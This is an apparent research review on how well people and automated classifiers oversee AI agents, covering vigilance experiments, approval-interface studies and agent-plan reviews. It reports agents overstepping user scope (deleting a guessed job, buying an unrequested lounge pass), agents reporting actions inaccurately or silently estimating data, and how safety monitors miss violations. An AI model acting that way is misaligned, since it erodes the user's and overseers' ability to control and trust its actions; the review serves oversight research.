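Approvals usually happen in sequence, with a second person reviewing the first person's finished work. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes a document-checking study in which second checkers spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable. Cymek and Manzey found something similar in a simulated chemical plant. Second checkers who could see the ratings of an almost error-free partner did fewer checks and missed more defects, while those who couldn't see the ratings did not reduce their effort. Pairs still did better than individuals, whether the ratings were visible or hidden.

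Participants in Cymek's 2024 experiments had no other tasks. They searched 320 blurry images, made to resemble mammograms, for a letter E among similar letters and visual noise. Only a tenth of the images contained this target. In the first experiment, with 60 people, second checkers could not see the first checkers' marks. In the second, with 57 people, they saw marks they believed came from a partner. Cymek had scripted these marks to be perfect for three-quarters of the session and absent for the last quarter, which contained nine targets.

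| Average result | Alone | First checker | Second checker | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks hidden: targets found, out of 9 per quarter | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Marks visible: targets found, out of 9 in the last quarter | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| Marks visible: seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Marks visible: false alarms in the whole session | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

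Neither experiment showed a significant loss of effort compared with working alone. With the marks hidden, pairs found 71% of the targets, while two people working independently at the solo success rate would have found about 64%. The pairs found more because each member had a somewhat higher success rate than people working alone. At those higher rates, pairs whose misses were independent would have found about 73%, so the members' misses overlapped only slightly more than chance would predict.

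When they could see their partner's marks, second checkers were faster than first checkers and raised far fewer false alarms. They found slightly fewer targets than people working alone, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance. Each group had only about 20 people, a sample size Cymek chose to detect large differences, so the experiment could have missed a moderate drop in detection. The test may also have been lenient, because a partner who marks targets steadily and then marks none for the last 80 images gives some warning that something is wrong. Second checkers did search a little more of each image in that last quarter. An approver would get no such warning from an agent that picks one wrong supplier among 46 payments.

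Together with the 1993 result, these studies suggest that people are most likely to ease off when they can see the work of a reliable partner and also have something else to do. A finance manager approving an agent's payments at month-end meets both conditions, because the agent's work is visible and usually right, and the manager also has to close the accounts.

### When errors are rare

People tend to miss a larger proportion of errors when prevalence, the share of items that contain an error, is low. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that started this line of research. When they cut the prevalence of targets in a visual search from 50% to 1%, the share that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Trained people can also miss many targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*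 cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, though these figures don't separate the effect of rarity from the difficulty of the images.

Researchers use signal detection theory to work out what changes. A person's sensitivity, d′, is how well they can tell a bad item from a good one. Their criterion, c, is how much evidence they want before they call an item bad. In the simplest version of the theory,

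```
share of bad items caught            = Φ(d′/2 − c)
share of good items wrongly stopped  = Φ(−d′/2 − c)
```

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

Suppose an approver with a sensitivity of 2 reviews the thousand payments of the earlier illustration, 59 of them flawed. With a criterion of 0, the approver catches 84% of the flawed payments and wrongly stops 16% of the good ones, so about 9 flawed payments get through and 149 good ones are delayed. With a criterion of 1, the approver wrongly stops only 21 payments but lets through half of the flawed ones.

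The approver can tell good payments from flawed ones equally well in both cases. Demanding more evidence before holding a payment cuts total mistakes from about 159 to 51, so an approver who wants to be right as often as possible has a reason to do it when errors are rare. But the company is worse off if missing a flawed payment costs more than about six times as much as holding up a good one.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people's criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "absent". The change in sensitivity was too small to distinguish from zero. Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift is probably smaller than the average, because smaller studies tended to report larger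 shifts, which can mean that journals did not publish weaker results. The researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons.

The effect may be weaker for approvers than for people in these experiments. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every item whether they had been right, and approvers seldom learn that. One task they describe, judging whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar face, resembles comparing a supplier's name with an invoice. In that task, rare mismatches were harder to catch only when the experimenters gave feedback. In some classification tasks without feedback, rarity even made people more willing to say they had found the rare item.

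Still, approvers do get lopsided feedback. A supplier will complain within days if a payment is late, but a payment to the wrong firm may go unnoticed for weeks. This could shift the criterion in the same direction as the laboratory feedback, though these experiments did not test that. Most of them also used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, close to the 6% in the illustration. Few covered rates below 1%, which a good agent might achieve.

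Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. Besides the change in criterion, people may stop searching sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people's minds wander more often when targets are rare, and that they miss targets while distracted. If so, the prevalence effect would be more like complacency, and urging approvers to be more suspicious might do little for those who have stopped thinking about the payment.

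### Planted errors

If people miss errors because they expect few, one remedy is to give them more errors to find. Airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below the standard have to take remedial training.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with students searching for letters. In the first experiment, 102 people looked for a T among Ls, and the T was present in 10% of displays. Adding 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary displays, with feedback on the planted ones, raised the share of real targets they found. This worked about as well as a burst of frequent targets in the middle of the session, which Wolfe and colleagues had tried earlier.

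In the second experiment, 160 people looked for two letters, T and O, with different mixes of the two among the planted targets. Planting targets improved detection of a letter more when a larger share of the planted targets were that letter. When all of them were one letter, people got no better at finding the other.

The third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 people. They detected 75.6% of real targets when the researchers also planted targets, compared with 68.0% when they did not, and false alarms did not increase. People looked at about the same number of items before giving up, so they were not searching more thoroughly. They looked first at items resembling the letter that the researchers had planted more often. Even without planted targets, people missed roughly 14% of real targets despite looking directly at them. This fits the circuit-board experiment, in which people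 also looked without seeing. A fourth experiment suggested that the benefit came from people's belief that targets were more common and not from the feedback alone.

For payments, the second experiment is the most important. A company that plants wrong amounts will probably get managers who check amounts, but the Tarnbeck payment had the right amount. To improve detection of wrong suppliers, the company would have to plant wrong suppliers with plausible names, so it would need to have thought of that error already. Planting errors is also a lot of work at the rate used in the second and third experiments, where a quarter of the items people searched were tests. An approver with 46 payments would get about 15 more, and somebody would have to invent them all and keep them from being paid.

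Other evidence is less favorable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that the earlier bursts of frequent targets also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people read each scan. Becker and colleagues say that airports use planted threats mainly for training and monitoring, and say only that they might directly improve detection.

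Planting errors would let a company measure how many errors approvers catch and give each approver individual feedback. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, expecting such feedback was enough to keep people from monitoring less closely, but the researchers knew which failures had occurred. A company knows which transactions contain errors only if it planted the errors or discovered them later.

### Delay, commitment and rotation

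Forced delays have had mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues made people wait before answering, but they still missed rare targets. Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which a forced delay reduced the shift towards answering "absent". A delay gives approvers time to look at the invoice but no reason to do so. Ten seconds on each of a thousand payments also adds up to nearly three hours.

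Becker and colleagues list other remedies with disappointing results. Showing people in real time which parts of a display they had not yet looked at did not stop them from missing rare targets more often than common ones, and neither did splitting each display into two smaller ones. Filming people improved their detection overall, but the disadvantage for rare targets remained. Having two people search together helped in one study but not in another.

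One change of instructions did eliminate the effect. The researchers asked people which item looked most like a target, instead of whether a target was present. People then had to choose an item in every display, including the great majority with no target. When the researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the effect came back. The drawback of always having to choose something might be more acceptable for a batch of payments. If a manager had to pick the most doubtful of 46 payments and telephone that supplier, the result would be one unnecessary call in a week with no wrong payments. This is a guess based on experiments in which people searched for letters, and the method would help only if the wrong payment looked doubtful.

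Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends this as one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which are designed to make a person think at the moment of decision. Answering first should prevent anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer one has already seen. For the Tarnbeck payment, the approval screen could hide the bank account number until the manager had typed the last four digits from the invoice. Before approving, the manager would see that the digits did not match.

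Cymek's 2024 experiments come close to testing this, since second checkers who couldn't see the first checker's marks had to reach their own answer first. In the last quarter of the session, pairs found 70% of the targets when the marks were hidden and 67% when they were visible. A mammography study that Cymek describes found a marginal advantage for hiding the first reader's diagnosis, along with slightly more false alarms. These comparisons suggest a small benefit at best, but they concern images where the second person can miss a target just as the first did, which is much less likely when typing digits from an invoice.

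The drawback is that someone has to open every invoice, which takes about four hours per thousand payments at fifteen seconds each. People may also dislike this approach. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users prefer systems that do less to curb their over-reliance.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests rotating reviews among teams, planting errors and appointing a weekly "AI skeptic". Neither source reports a test of rotation. The 1993 experiment did not test changing the person either, so its drop in detection after 20 minutes does not show that shorter turns would help. In Cymek's experiment with hidden marks, people sped up from 8.8 seconds per image to 6.9 over the session without finding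 significantly fewer targets, so working faster is not a sure sign that someone needs to be rotated out.

That also complicates a proposal by Mitchell and colleagues to watch for reviewers whose time per decision falls while their approval rate stays the same. A practiced reviewer could show the same pattern as easily as an inattentive one. In the circuit-board experiment, time per image fell from about 19 seconds to about 11 both for people working after the robot and for people working alone, so falling times would not have distinguished the two groups. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work to satisfy the measure.

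None of these experiments shows that a remedy lasts. Cymek's sessions took about an hour and the circuit-board task about 90 minutes, while Becker and colleagues measured the effect of planted targets over a few hundred displays. A manager might type the last four digits carefully for a week and then start copying them from the previous month's payment. Airports have the longest practical experience with planted errors, but without a comparison group, that experience can't show how much the planted errors affect screeners' performance.

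### Whether long reliance wears down skill

The experiments so far concern attention, which can return within seconds. Mitchell and colleagues make a more worrying claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that as automation takes over a task, its supervisors get less practice, until the only cases left for them are the ones they are least prepared to handle. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents likewise weaken the judgement and knowledge that people need to oversee them.

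They add that the problem could reinforce itself. Developers may treat a user's approval as evidence that an agent did well and use it in training. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favor confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Those make careful review less likely, so the next round of approvals is even weaker evidence that the agent did well. This could happen without any developer intending it, as long as approval counts as success whether or not anyone checked the work.

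This is a position paper with no measurements of its own. The research it cites includes studies of skill loss in several fields, people's reports of their own difficulty staying engaged, and recordings of brain activity. The recordings showed weaker connectivity between brain regions while people used a language model to write essays, but they do not establish that the same people would later write or judge an essay less well unaided. Self-reports are also limited evidence, because people may be poor judges of how well they are checking. In the circuit-board experiment, people who found fewer defects rated their effort and performance as highly as everyone else did.

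The classic experiments don't show whether relying on automation erodes skill, because twenty minutes is too short for a skill to decay. People in the 1993 study detected failures very well when they had no other task, so much of what looks like lost skill in an office could also be divided attention. The two need different remedies, because an hour without other work can restore attention but can't supply knowledge that a person has forgotten or never had.

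Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reasonably reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, and following a plan of many steps is harder than reading a page. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. But improvement could help or hurt, because rarer errors are harder to stay alert for, but there are also fewer of them to catch.

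People who approve payments are unlikely to forget how to compare two account numbers, but a company could lose the familiarity that comes from handling invoices every week, such as knowing that Tarnbeck Systems looks after the refrigeration controls and has never inspected the wiring. A manager who used to process invoices by hand may keep that knowledge for years, while a new employee who has only ever approved the agent's work may never acquire it. Mitchell and colleagues think the danger is greatest for people still learning a task.

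Their main remedy is for people to do the underlying work regularly without AI. An accounts office might process one batch a month by hand, which gives up the agent's savings on that batch. This would also produce the evidence that the argument lacks. If the company planted a few wrong suppliers in each of those batches and compared how well long-standing and new staff spotted them, it could see within a year or two whether the staff's ability to do so was falling.

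## Experiments in which people approve or refuse an agent's action

The laboratory studies used circuit boards and hidden letters as stand-ins for an approver's work. In 2026, several researchers tested approval requests directly by showing people an agent's proposed action and letting them allow or refuse it. The largest experiment measured how often people stopped dangers visible in the request. A much smaller one included dangers that came from earlier steps.

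### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approval requests appeared as they worked, and partway through each session the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did nothing dangerous. The vendor recorded each tester's decision.

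Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into safe and risky) decides for the user. The classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that it blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that it allowed. The other two figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

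| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, compared with about 16 expected if the two had missed commands independently. The correlation between their misses was still low, at about 0.09. The testers added little mainly because they caught few commands overall.

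Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop may reflect review fatigue, or testers may have come to expect harmless requests. Each session had only one dangerous command, so a tester who met it late had already seen a long run of harmless requests. The laboratory work on rare targets suggests that this expectation alone could make people miss more. Researchers could test this by planting an extra dangerous command early in some of the long sessions. If testers in those sessions caught more of the late dangerous commands, expectation would be at least part of the cause.

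The testers who reached 50 requests may also have differed from the rest, for example by working faster and reading less. Anthropic doesn't say how the researchers chose the position of the dangerous command or how many testers saw it late in the session, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop was due to session length.

The published results also omit how often testers refused harmless requests. Someone who refused one request in seven at random would have scored slightly better than 13.6%. In real use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's requests. If the testers refused harmless requests at that rate, they were responding to the danger, but only weakly.

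Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers had nothing at stake because they were not working on their own projects, and some may have assumed that actions in a test environment could not do real damage. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The 13.6% is best read as a measure of how people respond to requests that interrupt other work. A developer who reads every command before it runs on their own files might do far better, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

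### What the classifier could not see

The dangerous commands were local violations, since anyone who read the request could see the problem. The request for the Tarnbeck payment didn't reveal its problem, and auto mode's design suggests that its classifier would have had difficulty detecting it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The engineers remove the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. They also remove the results of the agent's searches and file reads because those may contain planted instructions.

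As a result, the classifier can't determine where a value came from. If the agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier has no way to check whether the agent found the ID in a search or made it up. For the Tarnbeck payment, the same kind of input would include the account ending 4471 but not the supplier search that led to it.

One of Anthropic's examples closely resembles the Tarnbeck error. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it. Auto mode blocks this because the user never named that job. The rule is sensible for deletions, where a person can usually say what they want removed. But a finance manager who tells an agent to pay the week's invoices doesn't name the suppliers, so the same rule would block every payment.

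The 89% depends on the commands being clearly dangerous. Anthropic had earlier tested auto mode on 52 real cases in which its agent went beyond what an employee had asked for, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of auto mode on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. It missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because it never examined edits to files inside the project. Among the actions it did examine, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the different tasks.

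OpenAI has a similar automated reviewer for its own coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that it refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped. They didn't give the same cases to people, so their result can't confirm the gap that Anthropic found.

Automated approvers often miss harm that doesn't show in the request, as the earlier calculations predicted. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 dangerous tasks and a harmless version of each. The user's request and the agent's command were identical in both versions, and only the code that the command would run differed. When Auto mode checked the agent, using a different company's model as its classifier, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% when nothing checked the agent.

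Wu and colleagues also tested their own approver model. When it had the whole conversation but couldn't see what the command would do, harm fell to 17.6%, but the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When they ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and showed the model the effects, harm fell to 7.8% and the model blocked only 1.0% of the twins. Seeing the effects let the model distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones, whereas its earlier caution had reduced harm by also blocking harmless work.

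A rehearsal like this would not help with the Tarnbeck payment, because the manager's screen already states the payment's effect.

People also find hidden errors harder to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a defect that passed the automatic checks. They readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. They were judging finished work, not answering approval requests, but an incorrect payment that matches its purchase order is falsely reassuring in much the same way.

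### Four versions of an approval request

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval request could help people catch cumulative violations, such as the one in the auditor example. Unlike Zhou and colleagues, who changed when people checked an agent's work, they kept the approval point fixed and changed what people saw there.

Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media communities, were assigned to four interfaces, 20 to each. After two practice trials, each person decided on 12 requests, six legitimate and six that broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, with up to 12 steps each. Two-thirds of the violations were cumulative and the rest were local.

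The first interface was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step in time order. The fourth was the researchers' own design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the effect of the requested action. It followed four principles:

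1. **Restate the user's intent.** The ledger quotes the original instruction word for word, so the approver doesn't have to rely on memory. In the auditor example, it shows that the user allowed summary totals only.
2. **Show the exact action.** The tool, file and recipient come from the system's own record and not from the agent's description. If any of them change after the approver has looked, the system checks again.
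3. **State the combined consequence.** Just above the buttons, the ledger explains that the attachment contains data from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. It doesn't call this a violation, so the approver still has to compare it with the instruction.
4. **Let the approver check every claim.** Each statement links to the recorded steps behind it, and the ledger shows missing evidence as missing.

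A ledger for the Tarnbeck payment might begin with the company's instruction to pay the firm that sent the invoice. It would then record that the agent found no matching VAT number, chose Tarnbeck Electrical Systems because the name was similar, and took both the bank account and the purchase order from that supplier's record. A link would open the invoice beside the search results. A manager who read this would at least know that the matching purchase order was not evidence that the agent had chosen the right supplier. But someone would have had to decide beforehand that the ledger should include how the agent chose the supplier.

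### More facts and better order

Approvers let fewer violations through with each step from the conventional prompt to the ledger.

| Interface | Violations approved, of 120 | Legitimate requests approved, of 120 | Comprehension | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
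| Chronological log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The ledger gave people more facts than the conventional prompt and made those facts easier to use. The researchers separated the two effects by also testing a log, which contained the same facts as the ledger in a different arrangement. Approved violations fell by 27 from the conventional prompt to the log, and by another 10 from the log to the ledger.

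The evidence is weaker on whether redesigning the screen would be worthwhile for a company that already shows its managers a full log. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced approved violations by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have made no difference. If the estimate stayed the same, narrowing the interval enough to exclude zero would require roughly 45 people per interface instead of 20, and probably more scenarios. The estimated gain in comprehension, 5.1 points, also has an interval that includes zero. The evidence is slightly stronger that the ledger shortened decisions, by about five seconds each. That interval just excludes zero, but the result applies only to this set of scenarios.

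People also refused more legitimate requests as the interfaces improved. Signal detection theory, introduced with the experiments on rare targets, can separate better judgement from greater readiness to refuse. I roughly calculated from the totals that people's sensitivity was about 1.3 with the conventional prompt and 1.8 with the ledger, while their criterion fell from about 0.75 to 0.2. So people with the ledger could tell violations from legitimate requests more accurately, but they also needed less evidence before refusing. If their sensitivity had improved but their criterion had stayed the same, the share of violations they approved would have fallen from 55% to about 45% instead of 24%. The extra suspicion may be a sensible response to seeing a restriction in the user's own words, but it is unclear whether it would last through months of harmless requests.

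### Violations that depend on several linked steps

The ledger made no difference in the cases that most resemble an upstream error in a payment. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 with the log and the same number with the ledger, even though all the relevant facts were on the screen.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better. The ledger seemed to help in the longest workflows, where people approved 13 of 60 violations with it and 20 of 60 with the log. Perhaps it helped them find the relevant step in a long history more than it helped them follow a chain of steps. In the Tarnbeck case, a ledger entry reading "the account came from the supplier record" would be accurate but useless, because the mistake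 was made one step earlier.

With 30 decisions per interface, a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The linked cases weren't unusually hard for people using the log, who approved a higher share of the other violations (32 of 90). The two interfaces may have tied at seven partly because log users were lucky on the linked cases. Even so, there is no evidence here that the ledger helps people follow a long chain.

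### When the ledger is wrong or silent

The researchers prepared the consequence statements in the user study, so all of them were correct. In practice, the statements would have to come from the lineage-tracking monitor described earlier. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately on 120 violations and 120 matching harmless cases. It detected 107 violations (89.2%), missed seven, and returned "unknown" for the other six. It detected local violations (38 of 40) at a higher rate than cumulative ones.

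Those misses could cancel the ledger's advantage. If approvers still let through 24% of the violations that the monitor describes correctly, but took the lack of a warning as a sign of safety and approved every violation it missed, they would approve about 32% of all violations, the same share as with the log. This assumption is pessimistic, especially for the unknown cases, where the ledger would show that evidence was missing. But participants in the automation experiments made this kind of omission error, and Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the ledger with deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries.

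The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. When the researchers set it to block every action it flagged or couldn't assess, runs with an executed violation fell from 52 of 120 to 6 with one agent and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent also completed four fewer harmless tasks. Both agents used small language models that are now old, but this matters less for the monitor, which judges only the agent's actions.

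The monitor raised false alerts on only 5 of the 120 harmless cases, but false alerts would matter more in accounts payable, where far fewer than half of transactions are wrong. In the earlier illustration, 59 of 1,000 payments were flawed. At the same detection and false-alert rates, the monitor would correctly flag about 53 of those and wrongly flag about 39 good payments, so roughly two in five alerts would be false.

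Hossain and colleagues propose that the monitor block clear violations and send uncertain cases to a person, with an explanation of what evidence is missing. At the rates in their test, 1,000 payments would produce about 19 uncertain cases, three of them flawed. An approver could spend several minutes on each uncertain case. Errors would also be more common among these cases, at about 16% instead of 6%, which should make it easier to stay alert. These figures are based on only eight uncertain cases, and such cases would be much more common at a company with poor records.

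### What the extra reading costs

The median times give a rough estimate of the labour involved. The next table applies each interface's results to the same 1,000 payments, of which 59 are flawed and 941 are good.

| Interface | Reviewer hours | Flawed payments approved | Good payments refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 4.5 | 32 | 78 |
| Exact details | 6.5 | 26 | 94 |
| Chronological log | 10.7 | 19 | 118 |
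| Ledger | 9.2 | 14 | 133 |

Replacing the conventional prompt with the ledger takes an extra 4.7 hours and stops 18 more flawed payments, or about 16 minutes for each. It also holds up 55 more good payments. If someone spent five minutes sorting out each of those, the extra time would roughly double to half an hour per flawed payment stopped. That would still be worthwhile for invoices as large as Tarnbeck's. If only five in 1,000 payments were flawed, however, the extra reading alone would take about three hours for each one stopped, and the company might do better to use the full ledger only for payments above a certain amount.

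The hours are probably too low, because a median gives little weight to the few decisions that take several minutes. The error counts are even less certain, because they are accurate only if people refuse as readily when 6% of requests are bad as they did when half were, which the experiments on rare targets give good reason to doubt. In the earlier illustration of that effect, approvers who wanted to avoid holding up good payments had a criterion of 1. An approver with that criterion and the ledger's sensitivity would refuse only about 28 good payments but approve 32 flawed ones, as many as people approved with the conventional prompt. A better screen could therefore lose most of its benefit if errors were so rare that people stopped expecting them.

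### Comparing the experiments

Testers refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while volunteers in the other experiment refused between 45% and 76% of violations that were mostly harder to see. These results don't show that hidden problems are easier to catch, because the two experiments differed in almost everything else. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a third experiment, which differed just as much from the first two. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The table includes only the 34 people who had to decide on every action.

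| | Anthropic | Hossain and colleagues | Yan |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 paid testers | 80 volunteers | 34 paid participants |
| What they were doing | Coding | Judging requests | Supervising an assistant |
| Bad requests | One per session | 6 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| Where the problem showed | In the request | Mostly in earlier steps | In the request, when compared with the task |
| Bad requests refused | 13.6% | 45% to 76%, depending on the interface | 60% |

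Anthropic's testers were interrupted by approval requests while they had code to write, whereas Hossain and colleagues' volunteers only had to judge requests and could have guessed after a few trials that many were bad. Attention and expectation both matter in the laboratory, and both favored the volunteers. The experiments can't show how much of the gap came from either factor or from the many other differences between the two groups.

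They also counted different things as failures. Two of the seven extra actions in Yan's experiment were phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the 34 people allowed, and buying a $25 lounge pass, which 32% allowed. Some of those who allowed the pass may have overlooked that nobody had asked for it, but others may have decided that they wanted it. If a person who is entitled to spend the money agrees to something new, the approval has worked as intended. The finance manager did not make that kind of choice about the Tarnbeck payment.

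This may explain why reducing the number of requests did not help in Yan's experiment. For another 44 people, an AI model automatically approved eight harmless actions and left ten for the person to decide. Those ten included all seven of the extra actions, so bad requests made up a larger share of what these people reviewed. They still approved 46% of the extra actions, compared with 40% among people who decided on all 18 requests. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, and someone who had read a request and thought it was fine would not change their mind because there were fewer requests or more frequent problems.

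The other 35 people first set general rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could allow each kind of action, forbid it or decide each time. They chose to decide each time for 81% of the rules, and then approved 67% of the extra actions they were asked about under those rules. This was the highest approval rate of the three groups, but the comparison isn't fair because actions covered by a stricter rule never reached them. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so an approver's sense of control is a poor guide to how much they stop.

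People approving payments face a harder combination of conditions than any of these experiments tested. Errors are rare, as in Anthropic's study, but often come from earlier steps, as in Hossain and colleagues' study, and approvers usually have other work to do. An experiment could test this combination by giving testers ordinary work, placing a single upstream error among 50 or more requests, and showing half the testers a log and the other half a ledger. If the log and ledger performed as they did in Hossain and colleagues' study, the experiment would need about 900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is fewer than Anthropic hired, but if people missed most errors with either interface because errors were so rare, the difference could shrink and the experiment would need more people.

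## Experiments in which people review an agent's plan or its record of steps

The log and the ledger gave approvers part of an agent's history when it asked for a decision. Some agents show much more, starting with a plan the user can change, followed by a description and screenshots of each action. In experiments, people still missed many upstream errors even though the step that went wrong was on the screen, and reviewing the plan helped only with some kinds of error.

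### Errors in plain view

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft whose agent operates a web browser. The system lists the plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions on one side of the screen, and shows the browser on the other.

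In the first study, each person ran three tasks at once. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

| Task | Attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The shopper whose pizza order went wrong had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The shopper read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

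In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the examples in the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. In six of the aquarium attempts, it estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none found the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

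In these tasks, the agent made choices without presenting them as choices. A log of the Tarnbeck payment could record a choice the same way, with a line such as "found supplier record: Tarnbeck Electrical Systems". Some people had doubts but dropped them. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said this defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway.

Running three tasks at once probably made checking harder, as the laboratory work on divided attention predicts. But people choose these agents partly so they can do something else while the agents work. Eight of the 12 participants said they wanted to leave the agent running and come back to review its work.

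### Three shorter displays

People found the full record long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three summaries of it. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display explained the answer in a short text, with links from its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions. It put less emphasis on the agent's steps.

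Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each display to judge one right answer and two wrong ones. They could call an answer right, wrong or impossible to confirm, and the researchers accepted "impossible to confirm" as correct for some tasks.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
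| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Each percentage for wrong answers is based on about 23 judgements, and each display was tested with its own tasks. People may have done best with the specification partly because its tasks were easier, although they also spent longest on it.

For the Tarnbeck payment, a specification could list the assumption that "Tarnbeck Electrical Systems" was the firm on the invoice, which would direct the manager to the mistake. But the researchers wrote the displays by hand, and an automatic version would first have to identify the match as an assumption.

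### How a reasonable process makes a wrong result acceptable

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Others noted that the agent had visited a logical website or followed its plan.

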